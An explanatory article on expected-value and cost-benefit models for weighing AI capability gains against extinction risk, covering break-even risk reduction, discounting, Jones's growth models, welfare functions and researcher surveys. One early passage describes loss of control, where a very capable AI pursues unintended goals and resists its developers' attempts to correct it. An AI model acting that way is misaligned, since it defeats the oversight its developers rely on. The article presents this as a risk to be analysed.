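# Expected-value models of the trade-off between AI capability and AI safety

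## What is being decided, and a first calculation

Expected-value models of AI capability and AI safety help governments and AI developers decide how much progress in AI to give up for how much safety. Capability means what AI systems can do, and safety means protection from the harm they might cause, including human extinction. The analyst expresses the benefits of more capable AI, the cost of safety measures and the harm from a catastrophe in one unit, usually dollars. The analyst then weights each possible outcome by its probability and compares policies by their average outcome.

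Jones (2023) points out in *The A.I. Dilemma* that the benefits and dangers of AI are correlated, because AI seems most likely to threaten human survival in the same circumstances in which it could raise living standards enormously. A policymaker who expects very large gains therefore has some reason to expect a larger risk too.

That policymaker must decide whether to proceed with a more capable generation of AI at all, how much to spend on making it safe, and how long to wait before building or releasing it. Whether to proceed is a yes-or-no choice that weighs the whole gain from the technology against the whole added chance of catastrophe. Spending is a matter of degree, and the useful comparison is between one more dollar and the risk it removes. Waiting is also a matter of degree, and a longer wait means people go without the technology's benefits for longer. These decisions affect one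 another, since money for testing can shorten the wait, and a long enough wait amounts to a decision not to proceed.

### Benefits, harms and safety measures

Most models include two kinds of benefit, income and health. AI may speed up economic growth by helping people produce more and invent faster. It may also prevent deaths by improving drugs, diagnoses and medical research. Analysts count health separately so that they can compare the lives AI saves with the lives it might end, without putting a monetary value on a life.

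The harms vary far more in size. AI systems give wrong advice, leak private data and displace workers. People use them to commit fraud and break into computer networks, and might use them to develop biological weapons. A very capable system might also pursue goals its developers never intended and resist their attempts to correct it, a failure researchers call loss of control. Expected-value models focus on catastrophic harms, and many include only extinction, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

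A safety measure is anything people do to lower AI risk that takes extra money, causes delay or reduces performance. Examples are research on controlling AI systems, testing before release, limits on who may use a system, and slower development, including the slowdowns of frontier development (work on the most capable models) that several people proposed in 2026. Researchers use the term safety tax for the combined expense, delay and lost performance of a safe AI system compared with a less safe equivalent. The cost of delay is the part of this tax that consists of the income, health and other benefits people lose because AI capabilities arrive later.

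Some safety measures also raise capability, so the trade-off is not universal. For instance, developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Researchers worked on this technique partly to make AI systems follow human intentions, and it also made the systems much more useful. When a measure improves both safety and capability, the policymaker gives up nothing and needs no model to justify it. But if safety research speeds up capability, dangerous systems may arrive sooner, and an analyst should count that extra risk against the research.

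### The basic concepts

The expected value of an option is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. A 1% chance of losing $1,000, with no loss otherwise, has an expected value of minus $10. An option's expected-value loss is how far its expected value falls below that of the best available option, given present information. The best option has an expected-value loss of zero, even if it later turns out badly.

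Often nobody knows how much a safety measure would reduce the risk, and then it helps to turn the question round. Write C for the measure's total cost, L for the loss if the catastrophe happens, and Δp for the cut in its probability. The measure is worth its cost if

Δp × L ≥ C.

The break-even risk reduction, C/L, is the smallest reduction that satisfies this condition. A policymaker can then ask whether the measure would plausibly reduce risk by at least that much, which is easier than estimating the exact reduction. US regulators call this threshold or break-even analysis.

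Analysts combine deaths and dollars in one sum by using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will give up for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled to one death averted. Suppose that 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds 1 in 10,000 to their yearly risk of dying. Together they receive $10 million a year, and the added risk kills one of them a year on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million, although no particular person has agreed to die for that sum. Sunstein, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency arrived at about $6.1 million in this way, using market evidence on the pay people accept for riskier work and the prices they pay for safer goods. A round figure for US policy today is $10 million, though the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance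 on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) lists $9.1 million for 2012 and $14.2 million for 2025.

Discounting converts future amounts into present ones. At a discount rate r, a dollar that arrives in t years is worth e^(−rt) dollars now. A yearly income that starts at Y and grows forever at a rate g is worth Y/(r − g) now if r is larger than g. Otherwise, the sum is infinite and the method doesn't work. The income is worth fifty times its first year if r exceeds g by two percentage points, and twenty-five times if the gap is four points.

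Governments choose the discount rate for their own analyses and sometimes change it. *Circular A-4* (2025), a journal article on US federal guidance, describes how a 2023 revision lowered the central inflation-adjusted rate from 3% to 2%. The revision also replaced a second rate of 7%, which represented the return on capital, with another method. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues the guidance, rescinded the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Two months later, OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) restored the 1992 text of a related circular on discount rates.

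The last concept is for risks that persist over time. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up from year to year, but probabilities do not, because the world can end only once. To see how the two relate, take a period over which the hazard adds up to H and cut it into n short slices, each with a chance H/n of catastrophe. The chance of surviving all the slices is (1 − H/n)^n, which approaches e^(−H) as the slices get shorter. So

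probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H).

Jones uses this formula with an invented hazard of 1% a year. Over 40 years the hazard adds up to 0.40, which gives a 33% probability of catastrophe. When the total hazard is small, the probability is almost equal to it. For example, a total of 0.01 gives a probability of 0.995%.

### Where the method comes from

The rule of choosing by expected value, or by a refinement of it, comes from decision analysis. *Decision Analysis in Management Science* (Smith and von Winterfeldt, 2004) traces that field back at least to Daniel Bernoulli. In 1738 Bernoulli observed that people who buy insurance are not maximizing their expected money, and proposed that they maximize expected utility, where utility measures how much the money matters to them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the rule from axioms about rational preference in 1947, taking the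 probabilities as given. Leonard Savage extended it in 1954 to people who have to supply their own probabilities, as anyone must when estimating the chance of an event that has never happened. Ronald Howard first used the name "decision analysis" in 1966. Governments meanwhile developed cost-benefit analysis for regulation. An executive order by President Clinton has required US federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major rules since 1993 (Robinson, *Guidance Is Not Enough*).

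Richard Posner, a US appeals judge and law professor, applied this regulatory arithmetic to the end of civilization in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He called his main tool inverse cost-benefit analysis. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a long, critical review of the book, explains it using asteroids. Spending on the asteroid threat was then about $4 million a year. An asteroid two kilometers across might kill 1.5 billion people, a loss of $3 quadrillion at $2 million a life. Dividing the spending by the loss gives about 1 in 800 million, the yearly probability at which that spending would be about right. The estimated probability of such a strike was much higher, about 1 in 250,000 a year, so Posner concluded that the world should spend more.

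Parson agreed with Posner's conclusion but pointed out that Posner had compared the spending with the whole probability of the disaster, rather than with the part of it that the spending removes. If no available measure can lower a risk, nothing should be spent on lowering it, however large the risk is. The break-even risk reduction avoids this mistake because the analyst compares the cost of a measure with how much that measure lowers the probability.

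Posner also considered a choice much like the decision whether to proceed with AI. Some people feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might set off a chain reaction that would destroy the Earth. Physicists had published very small upper bounds on the probability, but the physicist Adrian Kent replied in 2002 that those bounds were not reassuring by themselves once expressed as an expected cost. Posner calculated that the collider's benefits exceeded its costs by $400 million before counting this risk. He valued the disaster at a loss of $600 trillion and gave it a probability of 1 in 10 million a year, which makes the expected loss about $500 million over ten years of operation at a 3% discount rate. On these figures, the laboratory should not have built the collider.

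Small changes to the inputs reversed the answer. Parson calculated that with another research team's bound of 1 in 500 million a year, the risk costs only $10 million and the collider passes easily. But the $600 trillion depended on a value of $50,000 per life, because Posner had cut the usual value about a hundredfold for very improbable deaths. Parson found the reasons for that cut unpersuasive, and a conventional value would multiply the cost of the risk by 40 to 100, enough to outweigh the collider's gain again. Parson concluded that such calculations helped somewhat in framing the question but not in answering it. The numbers for AI are no firmer, but a first calculation is still worth doing because it shows which of them matter.

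### An illustrative example: a six-month delay

This example is illustrative. Its inputs are round numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, and none of them is a forecast.

Suppose the US government is considering a testing program for the most capable AI systems. The program costs $100 billion directly and delays those systems by six months. US gross domestic product (GDP) is $30 trillion a year, and the new systems will add one percentage point to its growth rate from the day they arrive. The discount rate is two percentage points higher than the GDP growth rate with AI included. About 3 million Americans die each year, and the systems would prevent a tenth of those deaths. The value of a statistical life is $10 million.

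Take the lost income first. Half a year without the extra point of growth leaves GDP 0.5% lower than it would have been, or $150 billion a year at today's scale. The economy never makes this up, because once the delay is over it grows at the same rate as it would have done without the delay, only from a lower level. The loss therefore grows in step with GDP, and with a gap of two points between the discount rate and growth its present value is

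$150 billion ÷ 0.02 = $7.5 trillion.

(An exact calculation, which lets the shortfall open up gradually over the six months, gives $7.4 trillion.)

The systems would prevent 300,000 deaths a year, so 150,000 more people would die during a six-month delay. Valued at $10 million each, those lives add $1.5 trillion to the program's cost. The direct cost of $0.1 trillion brings the total to $9.1 trillion.

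On the other side is the catastrophe. The United States has about 340 million people. At $10 million each, extinction would cost $3,400 trillion, before counting anyone abroad or anyone not yet born. The break-even risk reduction is

$9.1 trillion ÷ $3,400 trillion ≈ 0.0027,

or about 0.27 percentage points. The program is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of extinction by at least that much, roughly 1 chance in 370.

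This figure is easier to judge per person. The program costs each American about $27,000, of which about $22,000 is future income. At $10 million per statistical life, a person would pay slightly more than $27,000 to remove a 1-in-370 chance of being killed, so the program is just worth its cost.

The required reduction of 0.27 percentage points is absolute, so whether a program can achieve it depends on the initial risk. If the probability of extinction is 5%, the program has to remove about a twentieth of it. If the probability is 1%, the program has to remove more than a quarter. If the probability is 0.1%, even removing the risk entirely would not be enough. The required reduction can look small when expressed as a hazard rate. A hazard of 1% a year for ten years gives a 9.52% probability of catastrophe. Lowering the hazard to 0.97% a year would reduce that probability to 9.24%, just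 enough to break even.

Suppose the program would actually cut the risk by 0.5 points. That cut is worth $17 trillion, so rejecting the program has an expected-value loss of $7.9 trillion and adopting it has none. If the program would cut the risk by only 0.1 points, the cut is worth $3.4 trillion, and adopting the program has an expected-value loss of $5.7 trillion.

Expected-value loss is easy to confuse with expected regret, which is the shortfall from the best option in each possible state of the world, averaged over the states. The 0.5-point program changes nothing in 99.5% of cases, either because no catastrophe was coming or because the program would not have stopped it, and in those cases the country has spent $9.1 trillion for no return. Adopting the program therefore has an expected regret of about $9.1 trillion even though it is the better choice, because regret compares the decision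 with what the country would have chosen with perfect foresight. Rejecting it has an expected regret of about $17 trillion, because in the remaining 0.5% of cases the country loses everything the program would have saved. The difference is $7.9 trillion, the same as the expected-value loss from rejecting the program, so both measures rank the options in the same order.

Changing one input at a time shows which of them drive the result.

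| Change to the example | Total cost ($ trillion) | Break-even risk reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 0.27 |
| Direct cost of $200 billion instead of $100 billion | 9.2 | 0.27 |
| No delay | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| AI adds five points to growth instead of one | 39.1 | 1.15 |
| Discount rate four points above growth instead of two | 5.4 | 0.16 |
| Value of a statistical life of $14.2 million, as at DOT | 9.7 | 0.20 |

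The direct cost is only about 1% of the total, and doubling it leaves the break-even figure at 0.27 points. Almost all of the cost comes from the delay. Each day of delay costs about $49 billion, so the $100 billion program costs about as much as two days of waiting. If the government could run the same tests without causing any delay, the program would have to cut the risk by only 0.003 points, or about 1 chance in 34,000, to break even. On these numbers, a much more expensive program would be worth it if it shortened the delay by even a few weeks.

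The required cut in risk also depends heavily on the size of AI's benefits. If AI adds five points to growth instead of one, the lost income rises to $37.5 trillion and the program has to cut the risk by more than a percentage point. This assumes that the discount rate stays two points above growth, so the rate must also rise by four points. If the economy would grow at 2% a year without AI, the original example needs a discount rate of 5% and the five-point version needs 9%. With a discount rate of 5% and growth of 7%, the cost of the delay would be infinite. Even in the original example, where growth is 3%, the official US rates of 2% and 3% would be too low to give a finite answer, while 7% would give the four-point gap in the table.

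A higher value of a statistical life makes the program look better because it raises the cost of extinction more than the cost of the delay. But the 150,000 people who die because of the delay are 0.044% of the population, so the program has to cut the risk of extinction by at least 0.044 percentage points just to offset their deaths, whatever a life is worth in dollars.

### What the example takes for granted

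The 0.27-point figure depends on several assumptions that are easy to miss in the arithmetic. Anyone building a serious model has to justify or replace each one.

- An extra dollar is worth the same however rich people become. If it is worth less to richer people, the growth that the delay costs is worth less too, and in Jones's growth model the acceptable risk depends heavily on how fast this happens.
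- Extinction is a very large number of ordinary deaths. The value of a statistical life comes from small risks, and the usual theory treats it as constant only up to a risk of about 1 in 1,000, according to Parson. The break-even cut in the example is almost three times that size.
- Only Americans alive today count. Posner doubled the number of deaths in the worst asteroid strike to allow for future lives not lived, and the same adjustment here would halve the break-even figure to about 0.13 points.
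- AI raises the growth rate permanently. If AI instead gave the economy a one-time lift to a level that it would reach anyway after the delay, the lost income would be temporary and much smaller.
- Someone can estimate how far the program lowers the probability of catastrophe. The break-even figure says how large the cut must be, and gives no evidence on how large it is.
- The program comes in one size. In practice a government can buy more or less testing, and the first $10 billion may remove more risk than the last $10 billion.
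- Time by itself leaves the risk unchanged. Six extra months could lower it, if researchers use them well, or raise it, if dangerous systems that already exist stay in use without better safeguards.
- The government decides once, with what it knows now. Testing may also reveal how dangerous the systems are before anyone releases them, and the example gives no credit for the value of that information.
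- Nobody else reacts. If a rival company or country releases an equivalent system during the six months, the delay costs Americans less growth and also buys them less safety.
- Extinction is the only catastrophe. Parson notes that for some risks the largest part of the expected loss may come from moderate disasters, which are less severe but more likely.
- The average is all that matters. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls expected value an insufficient guide for a risk-averse decision maker, who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Other catastrophes complicate the matter further. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck argue, in a paper that the American Economic Association has summarized for general readers, that conventional cost-benefit analysis can break down for global disasters, because each one is a background risk that affects how much people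 will pay to avoid the others.
- Passing the test is enough. A program that removes 0.3 points of risk for $9.1 trillion passes, but the government should still reject it if a lighter program would remove the same risk with one month of delay.

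## Choosing how to value growth, lives and future people

An analyst who adds up dollars and statistical lives has already chosen a welfare function, which is a rule for scoring a society by people's incomes, how long they live and how many of them there are. A different rule can reverse the decision even if the facts about AI stay the same. *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the published version of a 2023 paper by the Stanford economist Jones, shows how this happens. Its growth and risk figures are only illustrative, so the paper is useful for showing how much the answer depends on the choice of welfare function.

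### How long to run a risky AI

Suppose AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g for as long as society runs it, and running it carries a hazard δ of extinction per year. Society chooses the number of years, T. To keep the problem simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Either everyone dies, or people consume c = c₀e^(gT) a year forever, where c₀ is consumption today. Death has a utility of zero, so expected welfare is proportional to

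e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

where u(c) is the utility of a year of life with consumption c. The size of the population and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they do not affect the best T.

Running the AI slightly longer costs δ × u(c) per unit of time, because it puts the whole of u(c) at risk. It also raises consumption by g × c, and each extra dollar adds u′(c) of utility. Society should continue while the gain exceeds the cost and stop when the two are equal, which happens when

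u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates it from a $10 million value of a statistical life for a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live. That comes to $250,000 a year, or about six times average US consumption of $40,000.

With g = 10% and δ = 1%, the ratio g/δ is 10. Society should therefore run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption instead of six. How rich that is depends on the curvature of utility, gamma (γ), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. To someone twice as rich, an extra dollar is worth half as much if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. Jones uses the standard formula

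u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

which becomes ū + log c when γ is 1. He chooses the constant ū so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption today. If today's consumption is 1, the results are as follows.

- With γ = 1 (log utility), a year of life is worth 6 + log c. This reaches 10 when consumption has risen 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 33%.
- With γ = 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1. Consumption has to rise by only 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a risk of 4%.
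- With γ = 3, a year of life is worth 6.5c² − 0.5. Consumption rises by 27% in 2.4 years, at a risk of 2%.

If the hazard is 2% a year instead, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should not run the AI at all. This holds for all three values of γ because Jones matched them to the same value of life today. Society should run the AI only if the hazard is below 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7% a year. In this model, curvature doesn't affect whether to start the AI, but it strongly affects how long to run it.

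Oddly, under log utility, halving the hazard from 1% to 0.5% raises the total risk that society should accept from 33% to 50%, because it becomes worth running the AI for 140 years.

### Why longer lives count for more than wealth

Jones's second model describes a single choice between adopting AI and never adopting it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10%, and the death rate may fall to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Adoption carries a one-time probability of immediate extinction. It is worthwhile if that probability is below the risk cutoff,

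1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI if humanity survives).

Future welfare loses 1% of its weight each year through discounting and another 1% through deaths. For γ = 2, welfare per person is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325 without AI, and 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7 with faster growth. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Jones's other cutoffs can be derived the same way.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
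|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite consumption adds so little at the higher curvatures because utility has a ceiling. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and cannot exceed 7. People who would otherwise stay at today's income forever would accept an extinction risk of up to 1 in 7 for infinite wealth. Jones's cutoff is half that because ordinary growth would bring people closer to the ceiling anyway. With γ at 1 or below, there is no ceiling, and people would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values above 1.

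Longer lives avoid the ceiling because a lower death rate, like a lower extinction risk, raises the chance that a person is alive at some later date. Jones therefore describes the two as being in the same units. Halving the death rate cuts the rate at which future years lose weight from 2% to 1.5% a year, which makes the future worth 66.7 years of life instead of 50. That alone would justify an extinction risk of 25%, and the extra wealth accounts for the rest of the 29% and 26.5%. An analyst who is unsure whether AI will deliver medical progress should therefore give that assumption at least as much attention as the growth rate.

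Both models also assume that a world without AI is perfectly safe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) criticizes this assumption because, if risky technologies already exist, further progress may lower the danger from them.

### How much a life is worth, and whether utility has a ceiling

Where utility is set to zero matters as much as the curvature of the utility function. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate cutoffs for an AI that raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, with a discount rate of 3%. The cutoff is 45% with log utility, 0.28% with γ = 1.5 and about 0.001% with γ = 2. The last figure is thousands of times smaller than Jones's 4.9%, although their AI brings much faster growth.

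Growiec and Prettner's cutoff is low mainly because they set utility to zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive, instead of fitting it to the value people place on their lives. Their cutoffs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ = 1.5, a year of life would then be worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's figure of six. Refitting their formula to Jones's value raises the cutoff from 0.28% to about 16%. Anyone who reports a very low cutoff should check the value of life it implies against the market evidence.

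The ceiling on utility is also open to doubt. In his talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines a society whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would probably conclude that utility levels off as consumption rises, since nobody can enjoy an unlimited number of horses. They would overlook the gains from goods not yet invented.

Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, try to measure those gains. The value of a statistical life equals the utility of a person's remaining life divided by the utility of an extra dollar. Interest rates provide evidence on how fast the second quantity falls, because people save until a dollar now and a dollar later are equally useful to them. This gives

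growth of lifetime utility = growth of the value of a statistical life + rate of impatience − interest rate.

In slides from March 2026, Trammell and Jones put the three terms at 6.0%, 1% and 4.7% a year for the United States from 1940 to 2024. On those figures, lifetime utility grew 2.3% a year, or about sevenfold over the period. The paper gives a more cautious figure of more than fivefold. The usual utility functions give roughly a doubling. Trammell and Jones suggest that new and better goods have raised the ceiling on utility.

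If AI did the same, the case for adopting it would be much stronger. With γ = 2, raising the ceiling from 7 to 8 on the day AI arrives would lift Jones's cutoff from 4.9% to 17%. But the historical estimate depends heavily on the choice of interest rate. If the correct rate is four percentage points above the rate on Treasury bills, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. The evidence is too weak to justify replacing the ceiling of 7 with any particular number, but it does justify showing how a higher ceiling would change the results.

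In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell concludes from the same reasoning that people's attitudes to financial risk show how curved utility is at one date, with the goods then on sale, but not how utility changes as new goods appear. If new goods make extra money more useful, people may not become more cautious as they get richer, whereas in Jones's models they do.

### Whose welfare counts

A planner could count everyone who will ever live, only the people alive today, or the average person at each date. The choice matters most when the future might be very long.

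The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out the consequences of counting everyone in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). Suppose that humanity could one day settle the stars in its own supercluster of galaxies. Even if each star supported only 10 billion ordinary humans, every second of delay would forgo more than 10 trillion potential lives. This looks like a strong argument for developing technology as fast as possible, but Bostrom concluded the opposite. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years loses a minute fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. By his estimate, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. (Existential risk covers extinction and anything else that would permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential.)

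At that exchange rate, a six-month delay has to cut the risk by only about 1 in 2 billion. In the earlier example, which counted only Americans alive today, the required cut was 1 in 370. The answers differ by a factor of several million, even though the facts about AI are the same in both cases.

Bostrom's result depends on giving future people nearly full weight. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, a future with constant annual value is worth only 1,000 years at the present level, so a half-year delay is justified only if it reduces risk by at least about 1 in 2,000. The result also depends on what faster progress achieves. Ord (2025), in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, models the value of the future as the area under a curve. If the end date is fixed, reaching every stage a few years sooner adds little to that area unless value is still rising exponentially at the end. Ord considers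 such growth unlikely over the very long run. Even if removing a percentage point of risk can be worth 10 million years of delay, there may be no known way to remove it.

For a planner who counts only existing people, the loss from extinction is the remaining years of those people's lives. Bostrom put this at about 40 years for each of the six billion people then alive, which he called a large disaster, but one in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. Such a planner also has a reason to hurry, because people who die of old age before advanced AI arrives never benefit from it. This reason becomes strong if advanced technology could extend lives enormously, and Bostrom built a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence around that argument.

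Jones's cutoffs of 4.9% and 29% don't depend on assuming that future generations matter. The formula is exactly the same if the planner discounts by 1% a year and counts only people already alive, who die off at 1% a year without AI.

A planner who cares about average welfare ignores how many people there are. Growiec and Prettner cover the range between average and total welfare with one adjustment to the discount rate, ρ. If population grows at rate n, the effective discount rate is ρ − νn, where ν is 0 for average welfare and 1 for total welfare. They also consider a planner who cares only about the worst-off person and would redistribute consumption equally.

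### Low discounting and population growth

Jones finds that caring more about the distant future makes a planner more cautious only if AI does not change death rates. He lowers the discount rate, net of births, from 1% to −0.45% a year, and assumes that AI brings infinite consumption. If AI does not lengthen lives, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1% for γ = 2 and from 2.6% to 0.9% for γ = 3, because there is more future to lose. But if AI also halves the death rate, both cutoffs rise to 91%.

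The reason is the effective discount rate, which is the net rate plus the death rate. Without AI it is 0.55%, so the future is worth about 180 years of the present. With AI it falls to 0.05%, so the future is worth 2,000 years. That is about eleven times as much, which justifies a 10-in-11 chance of losing everything.

The death rate has this effect because Jones holds the number of births per person fixed. When fewer people die, the population grows faster, by half a percentage point a year forever, and total welfare grows with it. If people instead responded to longer lives by having fewer children, so that the population grew as it would have anyway, the effective discount rate would stay at 0.55%. The cutoffs would then return to 3.1% and 0.9%, which shows that the 91% result comes from the extra people.

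Jones anticipates this concern and offers another example, in which the same number of people are born each year and each lives for a fixed number of years. Doubling their lifespan doubles total welfare, which justifies a 50% risk even with no discounting. A large cutoff therefore doesn't require permanently faster population growth, but it still requires a larger population, since twice as many people are alive at any time. If the population stayed the same size, a planner who adds up welfare at each date would see no benefit in fewer people living longer.

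Many people would object that a long life is worth more than two short ones, or at least that it matters to the person living it. They can express this by counting existing people separately or by valuing whole lives. Either way, the analyst should state the assumption about births, because it can change the answer from 3% to 91%.

Even when death rates stay the same, a lower discount rate can raise or lower the cutoff, depending on the utility function. In Growiec and Prettner's calculations with AI growth of 30%, cutting the discount rate from 3% to 1% lowers the cutoff from 0.28% to 0.22% if γ is 1.5. With log utility, the same cut raises it from 45% to 69%, because utility has no ceiling and patient people care more about enormous future wealth.

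### Rich and poor

People with the same utility function can disagree about AI if their incomes differ. With γ = 2, someone with average US consumption values a year of life at 6 years of consumption. Someone with half the average values it at 2.5 years, and someone with twice the average at 13. If AI raised everyone's consumption by 10% a year, the poorest would tolerate a hazard of up to 4% a year, the average person 1.7%, and the richest 0.8%. Jones explains in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* that an extra thousand dollars matters more to the poor, so poorer countries may be more willing to take the risk. This assumes that the gains would reach them.

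With log utility the disagreement almost disappears, and the same three people tolerate 1.9%, 1.7% and 1.5%. Evidence on how the value of a statistical life varies with income can help choose between these cases. In Jones's formula, 1% more consumption raises the dollar value of a year of life by γ + 1/6 percent at today's US average. The studies that Trammell and Jones cite find an increase of 0.7% to 1.5% for each 1% of income. Taken at face value, this puts γ between about 0.5 and 1.3. At 1.3, Jones's cutoff for 10% growth is about 15%. Most estimates of risk aversion that Growiec and Prettner cite are above 1, and they use 1.5 as a realistic value, which gives a cutoff of about 10%. An analyst should therefore show results for γ near 1 as well as for 2 and 3.

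The people who make the decision may have different preferences from those who bear the risk. Jones warns that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person. Growiec and Prettner make the same point about political leaders and the heads of AI companies, who may also feel that competition forces them to gamble. A welfare function that represents the public should not base its curvature on these decision-makers' preferences.

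### Extinction and separate deaths

Jones's planner treats a certain loss of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person faces the same chance of death either way. Jones notes that many people feel the two are different, and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives one reason to weigh the risk of human extinction more heavily than individual mortality. Let m be a person's yearly risk of dying individually and M the yearly risk of human extinction. A selfish person gives next year's utility a weight of (1 − M)(1 − m), so the two risks count equally. For a family or a planner who cares about descendants, births can make up for individual deaths, so the weight is 1 − M if the population is constant. Extinction risk still counts in full because nobody would be left to have children.

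By the same reasoning, a higher perceived risk of extinction makes people more impatient, so they invest less in the future, including in preventing extinction. Growiec and Prettner think people can avoid this only if they believe that a particular measure will lower the risk.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a stronger reason for treating extinction as special. He argued that the difference between a catastrophe that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is far greater than the difference between no catastrophe and the 99% one, because only extinction prevents all future generations. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, accept Parfit's values but question whether survivors would restore the population. In standard economic models, the number of children people have depends on their wages and wealth, which depend on capital per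 worker. Suppose a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half the capital. Capital per worker is unchanged, so each survivor has as many children as they would have had anyway, and the population stays forever at half the size it would otherwise have been.

If that is right, a war certain to kill half of humanity prevents as many future lives, on average, as a 50% chance of extinction. Jones's equal treatment would then be correct even for a planner who counts all future people. Alexandrie and Eden find that the population does recover in a Malthusian model, where a shortage of land or other resources limits it, but they note that economists generally consider that model irrelevant to modern fertility. Parfit's conclusion may still be right for AI, but defending it requires an argument about what happens after a smaller catastrophe.

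Some people consider extinction worse for reasons unrelated to the number of people affected, such as the end of human history and culture. An analyst can include this by adding a loss to the extinction outcome. If the added loss equals the value of the future without AI, Jones's cutoff for γ = 2 falls from 4.9% to 2.5%, or from 29% to 17% if AI also halves the death rate.

### Reporting results under several welfare functions

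*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, by the pseudonymous blogger harsimony (2024), compares welfare functions, assuming that AI doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year. Jones's original model gives a cutoff of 30%, and a version that credits AI with the faster population growth gives 52%. Giving extra people less and less value lowers the cutoff to 36% or 8%, depending on the formula. The 36% depends on the units used to measure population, so it is not a finding about AI. It comes from a formula that uses the logarithm of population, with today's population set to 1. Because death has a fixed utility of zero, measuring population in billions would change the result.

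The next table applies Jones's second model to five welfare functions. In every case, AI raises growth from 2% to 10%, and a year of life today is worth six years of consumption. The first row contains Jones's own results, and the other rows change only the discount rate and whose welfare counts.

| Whose welfare counts | γ = 1.01, growth only | γ = 1.01, growth and half the death rate | γ = 2, growth only | γ = 2, growth and half the death rate |
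|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today, 1% discount rate | 35% | 57% | 4.9% | 29% |
| People alive today, no discounting | 47% | 82% | 3.5% | 52% |
| All generations, constant population, 1% discount rate | 47% | 47% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| All generations, constant population, 0.1% discount rate | 60% | 60% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| All generations, fixed births per person, Jones's low discount rate | 56% | 99% | 2.4% | 91% |

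The analyst can then compare the cutoffs with an estimate of the risk, which has to come from other evidence. If the estimate is 0.3%, adoption passes under all five welfare functions. If it is 10% and AI only raises growth, the result depends on curvature. Adoption passes in every row with γ near 1 and fails in every row with γ = 2. If AI also halves the death rate and γ is 2, the result at the same 10% risk depends on whose welfare counts. Adoption passes if only existing people count. If all generations count, it fails when the population is constant but passes when longer lives make the population grow.

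A report to a government should present the results in this form, with a few additions.

- State the value of a year of life that the utility function implies, so that readers can compare it with what people pay for safety.
- Show the benefits from income and from longer lives separately, because the second may dominate the result and rests on different evidence.
- Say what happens to births when people live longer.
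- Give the discount rate and the weight on future people as two separate choices. A high discount rate can otherwise hide a decision to ignore future generations.
- Do not average the cutoffs. An average of 3.5% and 91% is 47%, a figure that follows from neither view. If the estimated risk falls between the cutoffs, name the value judgment that decides the matter and leave it to the people with the authority to make it.

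## Estimating the risk, the benefits and the cost of safety

A risk cutoff is useful only if there is an estimate of the risk to compare it with. Published estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe range from well under 1% to more than 90%. Nearly all of them come from asking people, so an analyst who uses one needs to know who answered, what event they had in mind, and how much the question's wording affected the number.

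### Surveys and forecasts

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of the roughly 20,000 they invited in the fall of 2023. They asked nearly all respondents one of three questions about the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

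| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

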